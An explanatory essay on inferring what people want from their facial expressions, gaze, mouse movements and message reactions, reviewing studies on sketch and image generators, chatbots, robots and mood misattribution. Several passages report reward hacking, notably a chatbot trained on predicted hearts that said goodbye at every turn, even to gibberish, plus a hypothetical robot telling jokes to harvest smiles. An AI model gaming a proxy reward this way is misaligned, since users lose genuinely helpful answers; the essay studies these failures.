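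Open complaints are also rare. Across 40,000 chat sessions, *UXBench* (2026) counted 199 complaints and 15,110 messages in which users repeated or rephrased their request. The counts are approximate because they come from simple automatic rules, but a system that looked only for angry words would miss most of these messages.

A rephrased request can still show what the user is criticizing. One user in Saito and colleagues' data asked for an Instagram profile for a watch shop, disliked the result and replied "SHORTER". The word expresses almost no sentiment, but it leaves little doubt that the problem was the length.

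## Which part of an image or an answer is a reaction about?

Timing is much less of a problem when a program generates a picture and shows it on a screen than when a robot is moving. The software records when the picture appeared, and if the viewer has nothing else to look at, a frown two seconds later is probably about the picture, whereas a robot would have made several more movements in that time.

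A reaction to a picture may be about only one of its parts. If someone asks for a watercolour of a dog on a beach and frowns at the result, the dog may have five legs, the beach may be missing, or the picture may remind them of a dog that died. Similarly, a frown at a chatbot's answer may be about one wrong date in several hundred words. A written complaint such as "SHORTER" helps narrow down what the reaction is about, which a facial expression rarely does.

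One frown at a picture of a five-legged dog on a beach can't show the image generator that the fifth leg was the problem. Frowns at many different pictures could, for the same reason that different tables separated the cup from the plate. If people also frown at five-legged dogs in kitchens and in snow, the learner can infer that the beach wasn't the problem.

### Learning from smiles at sketches

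The sketching program in *Learning via social awareness* learned from this kind of variation. The program, Sketch RNN, turns a code of 128 numbers into a drawing, so a random code produces a random cat or crab. The researchers showed 334 sketches to 28 people and measured their expressions through their webcams. One network, $D$, learned to predict the strength of an expression from the code alone. A second network, $G$, learned to change a random code $z$ into a better one by minimising

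$$-\log D(G(z))$$

which pushes the predicted reaction up. The researchers set the training to increase amusement and contentment, and to reduce sadness and concentration (which looks like frowning).

The program can only infer which part of a drawing caused a reaction by comparing whole drawings that got different reactions, because the procedure doesn't mark individual parts. After training, it drew cats with larger, smiling faces and whiskers, and the researchers concluded that people smile more at such cats. But they had only 63 to 69 sketches of each kind of object, so features that often occurred together would have been hard to separate. If the cats with big faces usually had whiskers, viewers may have been reacting to only one of those features.

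The drawings improved, which is a good result for so little data. In a double-blind test, people preferred the retrained program's sketches to the original program's about 62 per cent of the time (2,843 choices to 1,770). In another test, people looked significantly more amused and less sad when viewing the new sketches.

To account for differences in resting expression, the researchers normalised each person's reactions against that person's average expression. Sketches then gain no advantage from being shown to a naturally cheerful person. The adjustment should also remove a smile that lasts the whole session, which helps because some people smiled at the mere idea of an AI making drawings.

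Subtracting one average per person can't remove a smile that comes and goes for reasons unrelated to the sketch. People smiled at their own faces in the webcam feed, and one viewer smiled broadly at a drawing that was no better than a scribble. Viewers also tended to look sadder as they went through more sketches, so the subtraction would favour the sketches they saw early. Showing the sketches in random order would even this out eventually, but perhaps not over 60-odd sketches.

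The program drew one kind of object at a time, so a viewer's dislike of crabs couldn't make it draw cats instead. It is harder to separate dislike of a bad drawing from dislike of a drawing that shows the wrong thing. The original program's rhinoceroses often didn't look like rhinoceroses, and the retrained program's looked like them more consistently. Viewers may have frowned at the old ones because they were ugly or because they didn't look like rhinoceroses, and we can't tell which from the average strength of a frown.

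### Five pictures from one prompt

*FERGI* (Feng, Ma and de Sa, 2023) studied pictures that people had asked for, so a reaction could also be about whether the picture matched the request. The 33 participants wrote 576 prompts, and the image generator Stable Diffusion made five pictures for each prompt. Of these pictures, 2,827 were usable. A webcam recorded participants as they saw a message for five seconds saying the picture was on its way, then the picture for five seconds. They rated each picture and ranked the five at the end.

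Software estimated the intensity of 12 facial action units in each frame of the video. The researchers then calculated how far each unit rose while the picture was on the screen:

$$\alpha_i=\max_k \bar y_i^{(k)}-\bar y_i^{(1)}$$

Here $\bar y_i^{(k)}$ is the average intensity of unit $i$ over a tenth of a second starting at frame $k$, and $\bar y_i^{(1)}$ is the value when the picture appears. If one person's brow goes from 1 to 1.8 and another's goes from 0 to 0.8, both get 0.8. Subtracting the starting value removes the resting expression and any scowl that was there before the picture.

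However, the formula measures only increases. Suppose someone is smiling in anticipation with an intensity of 2, and the smile fades to 0.5 when the picture appears. The maximum is still the starting value of 2, so the result is 0, the same as for a face that never moved. A fading smile could well be a good sign of disappointment, but the formula can't detect it.

A lowered brow was the best single clue to a bad rating, although the correlation was only about $-0.18$. Smiles were less useful. Their correlation was 0.08 with the rating and 0.14 with the rating's distance from the midpoint. People seem to have smiled partly because a picture was striking, whether good or bad, much as they smiled at the taxi's crashes.

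Feng and colleagues trained a small network to use all 12 units to predict which of two pictures a person had ranked higher, and always tested it on someone it had not seen in training. Both pictures came from the same prompt and both reactions came from the same person, so differences in how much people's faces move mattered less. But the network did not learn what an expression meant for a particular person, so its predictions would be consistently wrong for someone who wrinkles their nose when delighted.

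The network was right for 59.4 per cent of 3,734 pairs, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The researchers also tested six existing models that score pictures without looking at anyone's face. The three trained on people's preferences among generated pictures did slightly better than the face network, at 60 to 63 per cent, and the other three did worse. A combination of the best three was right 65.8 per cent of the time, and adding the face network raised this to 68.6 per cent. Faces therefore provided a little information about preferences that was missing from the other models' scores.

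Comparing two pictures from one prompt also reduces the effect of the subject. Suppose that a reaction is the sum of four parts:

$$y=b+s+m+q$$

where $b$ is the viewer's mood, $s$ is their feeling about the subject, $m$ is how well the picture matches the prompt, and $q$ is how well it is drawn. The difference between the reactions to two pictures is then

$$y_1-y_2=(m_1-m_2)+(q_1-q_2)$$

Subtracting one of a person's reactions from another cancels the effects of mood and subject, as long as both are the same each time. A dog lover and someone who fears dogs could then rank five dog pictures in the same order. The difference still includes the effects of how well each picture matches the request and how well it is drawn, but it gives only their sum.

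Feng and colleagues collected the data needed to tell whether a person is reacting to a mismatch with the prompt or to a badly drawn picture. Participants rated match and fidelity separately, listed the parts of the prompt that were missing, and ticked off faults. But the paper reports facial results only for the overall rating and for six emotions, so it doesn't show whether people react differently to the two problems. In one example, a woman lowered her brow at a picture that she rated 2 out of 7 for match and 1 out of 7 for fidelity. She reported that it contained things she hadn't asked for and that there was something wrong with a body, so her frown could be about either fault or both.

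The type of emotion might help identify what a reaction is about, because it limits the possibilities. People who reported disgust tended to lower their brows, raise their upper eyelids and wrinkle their noses. Those who reported disappointment tended to lower their brows and smile less. But people who reported being scared also lowered their brows and raised their upper eyelids, and both movements generally lowered the network's rating of a picture. Someone who asked for a terrifying monster might therefore react strongly to the better of two pictures and have the network choose the other.

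### Looking at an answer

A reader's gaze could in principle show which sentence of a text they are reacting to. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded 59 online workers as they asked chatbots 1,336 questions about topics they had chosen. The software used a webcam to estimate which character of the answer the person was looking at about ten times a second, and it also recorded the mouse position. For 695 of the questions, workers saw answers from two different chatbots side by side and marked which they preferred.

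The researchers trained models to predict these preferences. Models that used only the text were right about 55 per cent of the time. A random forest, which combines many small decision trees, reached 64 per cent when it also used gaze and mouse movements. Its accuracy fell to 63 per cent without gaze and 61 per cent without mouse movements, so the mouse data contributed more.

The 64 per cent is probably a little too high. Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful features by training on all their data, including the answers they later used to test the model. This gave the model some indirect information about the test answers. When they used every feature, accuracy was 61 per cent, which is still better than text alone.

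The recordings contain a position for every tenth of a second, but the researchers condensed them into features such as the time spent on each answer and the furthest point the person reached. The forest used these features to predict which whole answer the person preferred, and did not locate the passage they liked. It learned, for example, that people tend to read further into an answer they like. If someone reads to the end because the third paragraph is excellent, the forest can give the answer a higher score without identifying that paragraph.

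After each conversation, workers in the study had to copy out a sentence they considered significant. Comparing these sentences with where the workers had looked could test whether gaze identifies the important passages, but Chang and colleagues have not yet analysed the replies.

For now, it would be risky to treat a long look as praise. People looked mostly at the early part of longer answers, and the layout affected where. They concentrated on the opening words of the answer on the right of the screen and on the middle of the first few lines of the answer on the left. A system that gave credit in proportion to looking time would therefore reward openings in almost every answer. Readers may also linger over a sentence because they can't understand it.

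Mouse position is even less likely to show which sentence a reader is reacting to. The pointer followed the reader's gaze closely in longer answers, apparently because people had to move it into the text box to scroll. This helps show which answer they are reading and roughly how far they have got, but the pointer can stay still while the text scrolls beneath it.

The researchers also used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models, and had GPT-4.1-mini score the results out of 10. Training with a text-only predictor raised the average score by 0.12, while training with the random forest that used mouse data but not gaze raised it by 0.35. Adding gaze reduced the gain to 0.19, even though it had made the predictions slightly more accurate. Chang and colleagues suspect that the model had fitted noise in the gaze data. As with DRIFT, the training applied to whole answers,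 so any dull or mistaken sentences in the preferred answer were credited along with the rest.

### Wanting the smile

In these studies, researchers used reactions to find out which pictures or answers people preferred. A designer can also have the system maximise the reaction itself. The sketching program came close to this, because its generator was designed to increase predicted amusement.

Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019), in *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, went further and used a predicted smile as a reward for a simulated car. They filmed five people who each drove around a maze for about 11 minutes, with no instructions except to explore. A network learned to predict, from the view through the car's camera, how likely the driver was to be smiling. The car then chose its steering angle by

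$$a=\arg\max_{a}\,\{f(x,a)+\eta\,h(x,a)\}$$

where $f$ is how strongly a model trained to imitate a human driver favours angle $a$ given the view $x$, and $h$ is the predicted smile for the view in that direction. The researchers set the weight $\eta$ to 6.

With the smile reward, the car drove for an average of 80 seconds before hitting something, compared with 53 seconds for the imitation model alone. It covered 46 per cent more ground per attempt because it crashed later, although its average speed was slightly lower. The researchers did not report a comparison with a network trained on the same smiles in shuffled order, which would have shown how much the smiles contributed.

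The drivers had been smiling at their own driving, and none of them watched the car that the network later steered. The network also had to attribute every smile to whatever was in view. If a driver smiled with relief after scraping round a corner, the network would have attributed the smile to the corridor beyond it. Zadok and colleagues say they weren't trying to model why people smile. Ignoring the reason may not matter for encouraging a car to explore, but it would matter for learning what the drivers wanted.

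Maximising smiles is different from using them to infer a reward. Suppose a robot has rearranged a shelf and wants to find out whether the owner likes it. The robot can also tell a joke. With invented numbers, the chance of a smile is:

| | Owner likes the shelf | Owner dislikes the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| No joke | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Joke | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the robot's reward is the smile, it should tell the joke, because the joke gives a reward of 0.9, more than any shelf arrangement does. It then has no incentive to arrange the shelf one way rather than another.

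A robot that infers the reward instead asks what the smile implies about the shelf:

$$\frac{P(\text{likes}\mid\text{smile})}{P(\text{dislikes}\mid\text{smile})}=\frac{P(\text{smile}\mid\text{likes})}{P(\text{smile}\mid\text{dislikes})}\times\frac{P(\text{likes})}{P(\text{dislikes})}$$

Without a joke, a smile multiplies the odds that the owner likes the shelf by $0.6/0.2=3$. After a joke, a smile multiplies them by $0.9/0.9=1$, so it provides no evidence. This robot gains nothing by joking, since its goal is a shelf that the owner likes.

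But a robot can infer a reward from smiles accurately only if it has an accurate model of what makes people smile. The second robot's model has to include jokes. If the robot used the first row of the table for every smile, it would triple the odds after each joke and soon calculate that the shelf was almost certainly perfect.

### Training a chatbot for hearts

Users of Meta's chatbot can press on a message and add a heart, which the company calls a Love reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict these hearts, then used its predictions to train the chatbot. Because a heart is a deliberate tap, it is easier to read than a facial expression, and it is attached to one message. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart.

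The predictor learned from a million examples. Each one contained a chatbot message, up to ten turns of the earlier conversation, and whether the message had received a heart. The researchers then trained three versions of the chatbot. All three had the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They tested the three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts each:

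| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28 per cent increase means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The helpfulness scores came from a separate model that had learned from the judgements of trained annotators.

Han and colleagues describe the goodbyes as reward hacking. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. When one user repeatedly typed gibberish, the chatbot answered each message with a warm farewell. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

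The researchers trace this to users often adding a heart as a friendly way to end a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Some of these hearts were presumably about the whole conversation, or about a useful answer several messages earlier, but the training credited the goodbye because the heart was attached to that message.

The word itself can explain only a little of the gain. If it doubles the chance of a heart, adding it to another 2.1 per cent of messages would raise the total number of hearts by about 2 per cent. Han and colleagues think the main change was a more cheerful tone, and hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. Their predictor had learned a lot about which messages sound nice, but they found it was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

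The predictor was also right that hearts would increase. Its average score rose by about 18 per cent for the middle version and 33 per cent for the strongest, and real users left more hearts on both. The mistake was to treat a heart as a judgement of the message it was on.

Han and colleagues themselves point out in an appendix that feedback at the end of a conversation may be about the latest reply, an earlier reply or something the user wrote. To investigate, they took a public dataset in which people had chosen the better of two replies, and kept one reply at random from each pair, labelled as good or bad. A model trained on these single replies was only about 3 per cent less accurate at choosing between replies than one trained on the pairs. This suggests that models can learn well without pairs. But every label in that dataset was about the reply it was attached to, so the test didn't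 include the misplaced praise that led to the goodbyes.

As a fix, they suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. The helpfulness model should accept a goodbye when the user is leaving and penalise one in reply to a greeting. In the meantime, they recommend adjusting the weight on hearts. They consider reward hacking an open problem.

People argued about this kind of failure long before anyone could test it. In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognise human happiness in faces and voices and use it as their reward. In a 2008 chapter quoted in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether a powerful enough machine of this kind would fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard replied in *Reply to AIRisk* that even simple networks can learn to tell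 a smiley face from a human one. He was right about that, but a better detector would not have helped with Meta's chatbot, because all of its hearts came from real people.

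## When does a reaction reflect something other than what the system did?

Meta's users were responding to the chatbot when they left a heart on its goodbye. But people also frown because they slept badly, had hoped for something better, or are tired from the last hour. Sometimes they dislike what a system did and don't show it.

### Misread feelings

A person who slept badly and frowns at a cup may believe that the cup is the problem. In *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983), the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore used two experiments to test whether people mistake a passing mood for an opinion.

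In the first study, 61 students sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room and described a recent happy or sad event in detail, which put them in a matching mood. The researchers told some of them that earlier students had felt tense and depressed in the room, told others that it had made people elated, and told the rest nothing. The students then rated how satisfied they were with their lives. Those in a sad mood were less satisfied than those in a happy mood, unless they could blame the room for how they felt.

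In the second experiment, an interviewer phoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days, pretending to call from out of town, and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People gave lower ratings on rainy days, unless the interviewer had first asked what the weather was like or said that the study was about weather and mood.

Schwarz and Clore (2003), in *Mood as Information*, explain these results by suggesting that people judge something partly by asking themselves how they feel about it. People then treat whatever they feel at the time as relevant unless something makes them doubt that it is. Schwarz and Clore think moods are easier to misread than emotions, because an angry person usually knows what the anger is about. Anger may affect unrelated judgements most once it has faded into an irritated mood with no particular source, which would fit Ellis's example of the brooding wartime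 leader.

This kind of mistake would defeat most of the methods described so far. If the person at the table mistook tiredness for dislike of the cup, they would look at the cup, frown at it and perhaps call it ugly, so their gaze and words would match their expression. Asking "do you like this cup?" would get the same mistaken answer. Asking "did you sleep well?" might do better, since it would work like the interviewer's question about the weather. But in both experiments, blaming the room or the weather changed only the ratings of people in bad moods, so a robot that asked a cheerful person how they slept would probably still get inflated praise.

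### Does the weather effect hold up?

The effect on rainy days was suspiciously large. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, puts it at 1.7 points on a 10-point scale, larger than the difference of about 1.5 points between people who had married in the past year and people who had lost a spouse. There were only about 14 people in each of the six groups, which combined two kinds of weather with three ways of opening the call.

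Studies of much larger surveys have reached different conclusions about whether weather affects life satisfaction at all. In *Subjective wellbeing*, Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2016) report robust evidence that it does, while Simonsohn describes the effect in the same 90,000 Australian observations as basically zero. Both descriptions could be fair, because even a tiny effect can be statistically significant in a sample that large. The answers had a standard deviation of 1.52, so if they were independent and split evenly between two kinds of weather, a gap of about 0.02 points would be significant. In *The impact of daily weather conditions on life satisfaction*, Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad also found a statistically significant effect in two Canadian surveys. Lucas and Lawless found none in a sample of a million Americans, even on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the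 season.

Simonsohn points out that the difference in the original result came from the rainy days, when people were less happy. Those days came several days into a rainy spell, so they were much like the days before them. This counts against one possible defence of the result, which is that Schwarz and Clore chose special days, including the first sunny ones after a long grey spell.

Schwarz objected that the experiment was about misattributed mood rather than weather, and that the surveys never measured mood. The objection is reasonable, and Simonsohn agrees that the surveys don't refute the theory. The surveys also didn't test whether asking about the weather corrects people's answers, so the evidence for that remedy still comes from two small experiments.

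Laboratory studies that change people's moods directly have had mixed results. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* describes experiments that put people in good or bad moods, with little or no effect on their answers about their work, health and personality. Job satisfaction may have been an exception, but the researchers ran so many tests that a few positive results could be due to chance. Mood may have more effect on people's opinion of the cup, because they have had perhaps three seconds to form it, rather than the years they have had with their job.

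Mood can also push a judgement the other way. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* describes an experiment in which people found funny film clips better after an upsetting film than after a cheerful one. In another, people in an unpleasant room rated their lives as a whole lower but their own housing higher, presumably because their housing compared well with the room. A robot that corrected for a grumpy person's mood by adding a fixed amount to every reaction would therefore sometimes make the error worse.

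### Letting a reaction be about nothing the system did

A designer can add a relevance variable to the model, which is 1 if the reaction is about something the system did and 0 if it isn't. If $\rho$ is the probability that it is 1, the chance of a reaction $y$ after action $a$ is

$$P(y\mid a)=\rho\,P(y\mid r(a))+(1-\rho)\,P_0(y)$$

where $r(a)$ is what the action is worth to the person and $P_0(y)$ is how often they make that face for unrelated reasons.

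Suppose that when people react to the robot, they frown at 70 per cent of bad actions and 10 per cent of good ones. Without the relevance variable, a frown multiplies the odds that the action was bad by $0.7/0.1=7$. Now suppose that only 30 per cent of reactions are about the robot, and that the person frowns 20 per cent of the time for other reasons. The multiplier falls to

$$\frac{0.3(0.7)+0.7(0.2)}{0.3(0.1)+0.7(0.2)}=\frac{0.35}{0.17}\approx2.1$$

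If the person slept badly and frowns 60 per cent of the time for other reasons, it falls to 1.4. The robot still learns from the frown, but it would need several frowns before giving up on the cup.

The robot could estimate $P_0$ by watching the person while it does nothing, and could adjust $\rho$ according to where they are looking. This should work for a steady scowl, but it would work less well for the mistake that Schwarz and Clore studied, since a person whose bad mood shows only when they judge something may look calm while the robot is idle.

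EMPATHIC didn't test a relevance variable because its observers had only the taxi to watch. EDITH came closer by ignoring users' glances at their text messages, but it was trying to detect spoken requests rather than signs of annoyance.

### Good outcomes that disappoint

A person can also frown at something the robot did well if they expected better. Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning*, compared three theories of what makes an outcome feel good: the reward itself, the prediction error (how far the reward exceeds what the person expected), or a comparison with what another choice would have brought.

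The theories are hard to separate because all three predict that people feel better when they win more, but their other predictions differ. If only prediction error matters, for example, raising the expected reward by a dollar should lower the feeling by exactly as much as winning another dollar raises it. The researchers estimated the effect of each quantity on people's ratings, then looked for the mixture of theories that best reproduced all of these effects.

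In their first experiment, 101 people repeatedly chose between two abstract images, each of which won or lost them up to $5. They saw what both images would have paid, and regularly rated how they felt at that moment. The second experiment had 191 people, fixed wins and losses of $2, and odds that drifted over time. These people rated how a particular choice or outcome had made them feel. The table gives the share of the pattern that each theory accounted for:

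| | Reward | Prediction error | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, feelings in general | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Experiment 2, feelings about the choice or outcome | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

All three contributed both times, but in very different proportions. Parr and colleagues suspect that the second question shifted people's attention from what they had hoped for to what they had received. If so, a robot learning the value of the tea should ask "How do you feel about the tea?" rather than "How are you feeling?" The two games also differed in other ways, so the wording may not explain the whole change.

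Nobody measured these people's faces, so how far a frown follows the same rules is uncertain. Suppose it does, with a strength of

$$y=0.2\,r+0.5\,(r-V)+0.3\,(r-u)$$

where $r$ is what the outcome is worth, $V$ is what the person expected and $u$ is what the alternative would have been worth. The weights are invented, but they follow the order in the first experiment. A person hears the coffee grinder and looks forward to coffee, which is worth 6 to them. The robot brings tea, which is worth 3. Their reaction is $0.6-1.5-0.9=-1.8$, so they frown at a drink they like.

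Because the weights add up to 1, the formula rearranges to

$$r=y+0.5\,V+0.3\,u$$

If somebody who expected nothing and had no alternative gave the same frown, the tea would be worth $-1.8$ to them, and they would rather have gone without it. A robot that treats the reaction as the reward can't distinguish the two people, and would stop making tea for both. It can also mistake a bad outcome for a good one. Someone who expects the robot to drop a whole tray, worth $-5$, and sees it drop one spoon, worth $-1$, has a reaction of $+3$ if dropping the tray was also the alternative.

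### Disappointment that spreads to later choices

The third experiment by Parr and colleagues, with 421 people, shows that watching what people choose next doesn't remove the problem. On each trial, a box contained a win or loss of $2. People picked an image, then had an even chance of getting the amount in the box or the image's payout, which was at most five cents either way. When they got the image's payout, they felt worse about it if the box had held a win rather than a loss. The box's effect on their ratings was about 30 per cent as large as the payout's (standardised effects of $-0.14$ and 0.47).

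People were also less likely to choose an image again if they had missed out on a win from the box while receiving the image's payout. The image had nothing to do with what was in the box, and all the images had the same odds. A robot that inferred preferences from these choices would conclude that people disliked certain images. In a sense it would be right, but the dislike came from disappointments that the images hadn't caused.

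The obvious remedy is to model what the person expected, and a simple version of this has had some testing. MacGlashan and colleagues' COACH in effect assumes that people expect the agent's usual behaviour, although it learned from a trainer's deliberate rewards, not from faces. It could not represent expectations that come from elsewhere, such as those of a person who expected coffee because they heard the grinder, or whose previous robot never spilled anything.

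Parr and colleagues modelled expectations in more detail, updating them after each outcome, and accounted for 44 to 86 per cent of the variation in how people rated their feelings afterwards. But they knew how much money each person had received and used it to predict the feeling. A robot has to infer the reward from the feeling, and a single reaction can't determine $r$, $V$ and $u$ together. The robot could estimate $V$ from what it has served on previous mornings, and so at least infer that someone who always gets coffee may be disappointed by tea.

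### Faces that go quiet

Even if a person's expectations stay the same, their face may react less as a session goes on. Candon and colleagues measured this in REACT, their two sets of recordings of people with robots. In both sets, they summed the activity of all facial action units, which measures how much a face moves but not whether the person is pleased.

The first dataset contains about 864 minutes of video from 72 people, who each played six games of Space Invaders with Nao, a small humanoid robot, and pressed keys to give it feedback. In the first two games, the robot never came to the player's side of the screen to help. It came over three times in each of the next two games, and once in each of the last two, after it had destroyed all its own enemies. Players' faces were more active during every visit in the middle two games than during the visits in the last two.

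This could be because people had got used to the robot. But the robot had also become less helpful, and people may have been less impressed by a partner that turned up at the end. Visits in the two middle games are easier to compare because the robot followed the same strategy in both. Faces were significantly more active on its first visit in the third game than on its last visit in the fourth, so the decline had apparently begun before the robot's behaviour changed.

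In the second dataset, about 160 minutes of data from 40 people, a robot photographer called Shutter took six pictures of each person. Before each picture, it took four actions to prepare the person, such as telling a joke, telling them to relax or turning its head. People became slightly less expressive over the 24 actions, but more expressive within each group of four as the picture approached. The overall decline was statistically significant but explained little of the variation in people's expressions, so a robot couldn't correct for it well just by counting actions.

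Suppose a person's smile has a strength of 4 at the robot's first joke and 2 at its twentieth. The later joke may be half as funny, or the person may find it just as funny but show it less. To tell which, the robot could compare the smile with the person's other recent reactions. If a mildly pleasing pose drew a smile of strength 1 early on and draws 0.5 now, both reactions have halved, which suggests that the person has become less expressive. But the robot would see the same pattern if the person had grown equally tired of its jokes and its poses.

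Candon and colleagues conclude that models should account for the history of an interaction. They did not compare models trained with and without that history, so their results show that reactions change but not how much modelling the change would help a robot. The recordings should make that comparison possible, because people in both studies also gave explicit judgements of the robot during the session. If a faint smile late in the session came with as much praise as a broad smile early on, a model that used the history could learn to treat them alike.

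### When the face shows nothing

People may also notice a mistake without showing anything a camera could use. Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, studied 240 conversations in which a social robot called Furhat explained recipes to 40 people. The robot's script included deliberate mistakes, in which it interrupted people, gave too much or too little information, or made irrelevant comments. After each reply to the robot, people pressed a button to show whether the robot's remark had seemed like a mistake or out of place.

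The buttons let the researchers study mistakes that people had noticed themselves. Earlier studies had relied on outside observers or assumed that everybody noticed the planned errors. People marked 27.2 per cent of the roughly 2,600 exchanges. The researchers then trained several classifiers to identify the marked exchanges from video of the person, using the three moments in each exchange when the face moved most.

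None of the classifiers did better than chance. The best had an AUC of 0.48, and guessing scores 0.5. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen mistake than to a randomly chosen exchange without one. To check that the method could work at all, the researchers trained the same kind of model on 139 short clips from an online collection, in which people looked either neutral or unmistakably confused. That model reached an AUC of 0.78. This is better evidence than its accuracy of 69.7 per cent, which it could have matched by calling every clip confused, since about 70 per cent of them showed confusion. However, the AUC comes from a test set of only about 28 clips.

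Part of the failure may be technical. In a check on 20 exchanges, the method for finding important moments caught only 30 of the 49 that the researchers had marked by hand. But people had trouble too. Seventeen raters watched 20 whole exchanges without sound and judged correctly whether each contained a mistake 56 per cent of the time on average. The best rater scored 70 per cent, the same as someone would get by answering "no mistake" every time, since only 6 of the 20 contained one.

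The raters recognised half of the mistakes and wrongly flagged 41 per cent of the other exchanges. When a rater said "mistake", the chance that there was one therefore rose only from 30 per cent to

$$\frac{0.3(0.50)}{0.3(0.50)+0.7(0.41)}\approx34\%$$

The raters also agreed with each other no more than they would have by guessing. If the faces had been misleading, for instance because people smiled at mistakes, the raters should have tended to make the same errors. Their disagreement suggests that most of the faces showed very few cues, accurate or misleading.

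Janssens and colleagues ask when users intend to convey negative feedback to a robot. People who know that a robot can't respond to a puzzled look may not bother to give one. The researchers acknowledge that their set-up may have discouraged participants further, because the robot never reacted to their expressions and its mistakes had no consequences for them. Participants also reported mistakes by pressing a button, which may have given them less reason to show a reaction on their faces.

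A blank face is therefore poor evidence that all is well. Suppose that people frown at 20 per cent of the mistakes they notice and at 5 per cent of everything else, and that 27.2 per cent of exchanges contain a mistake they notice. If the person doesn't frown, the chance that they noticed one is still

$$\frac{0.272(0.80)}{0.272(0.80)+0.728(0.95)}\approx24\%$$

A system that counted every blank face as approval would learn to repeat many mistakes. A relevance variable wouldn't help, because it only reduces the weight of reactions the robot can detect.

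Janssens and colleagues suggest designing conversations to draw out feedback where the robot needs it. They didn't test this, but they did ask participants for feedback through a button, which collected judgements that neither the classifiers nor the raters could recover from the video. Pressing a button after every remark is tolerable in a laboratory, but a robot in a kitchen would have to choose when to ask, perhaps only when it was unsure of its last action and a wrong guess would matter.

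## How can an experiment show which reading a system has learned?

A robot that learns from a person's facial expressions can perform well without having worked out what the person was reacting to. Suppose it practises carrying a cup, and each attempt ends after ten steps or as soon as the cup falls. Someone in a good mood smiles throughout, and the robot counts the smile as a reward of 0.2 per step. Dropping the cup at the third step earns 0.6, while holding on for all ten earns 2. The robot learns to hold on and breaks far fewer cups than a robot that moves at random, even though the smile had nothing to do with its grip.

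A better comparison than random movement is the same robot given the same amount of smiling, but with no link between the smiles and what it did. The robot in the example would learn just as well this way, which would show that it had made the general reading. If it were compared only with random movement, it would seem to have learned successfully from faces.

### When random rewards help

Rewards that contain no information can sometimes improve a system. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) summarises a debate about language models that practise mathematics and earn a reward for each correct answer. When researchers rewarded the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. A comparison with only the untrained model would have suggested that the random rewards were teaching it a lot of mathematics.

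Researchers disagree about the reason. The model may have seen much of the test before, since it could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of the problems from the first 60 per cent of each, while Llama3.1-8B could reconstruct only 3.8 per cent. Another explanation is that clipping, a rule that limits the size of each training update, strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also describes experiments in which random rewards did not consistently help and could make reasoning worse.

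Learners can differ in how much they improve from meaningless feedback. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two saved versions of a model called OLMo-2 on the same answers with the same random rewards. Over 16 paired runs, one version improved more than the other on average. A control for a face-trained robot therefore has to use the same learner from the same starting point.

### What each reading predicts

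Suppose a person frowned at a cup while a plate was equally visible. The experimenter can then change one thing at a time:

| Test | General reading | Frown taken to be about the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a choice of cup or plate | No preference | Chooses the plate |
| Shuffle the reactions within the session | Learns the same as before | Loses its preference |
| Replay another session's reactions, with the same average | Learns the same as before | Loses its preference |
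| Keep the face but move the gaze to the plate | No preference | Chooses the cup |
| Test after the face is neutral again | No preference | Still chooses the plate |
| Change the person | No preference for either person | Chooses the plate for the first person, and perhaps for the second |

Each test has a weakness that another can cover, so a system that passes one of them may still have taken a shortcut.

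### Choosing between two objects

Psychologists use the same choice test with infants. The distractor has to be as recent as the referent, the object the reaction is about, because a robot that relies only on timing would attribute the reaction to whichever object it handled last. Experimenters can present both objects at once, or reverse their order in half the trials.

Experimenters can also look up the values a machine has learned. As with the infants' playing times, they could use any fall in the plate's value to estimate the general effect. But a neural network may lower the plate's value because the plate looks like the cup. A distractor that looks quite different, such as a sponge, would make this less likely.

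The live taxi test by Cui and colleagues comes close to a choice test because the taxi had to choose which of three types of object to pursue. If it had registered only the observers' moods, it would have had only about a 2 per cent chance of ending up favouring passengers for 7 or more of the 10 observers. But the game gave the taxi the identity of whatever it had just hit, so the test doesn't show that the taxi could have distinguished that object from a distractor.

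### Shuffling the reactions

A shuffling test keeps every reaction from a session but changes which action each one follows. In this invented session, the robot offers a cup or a plate at each of eight steps, and the person smiles twice (+1) and frowns twice (−1):

| Step | Robot offers | Real reaction | Shuffled reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cup | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | Plate | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | Cup | −1 | 0 |
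| 4 | Plate | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | Plate | +1 | +1 |
| 6 | Cup | 0 | −1 |
| 7 | Plate | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | Cup | −1 | 0 |

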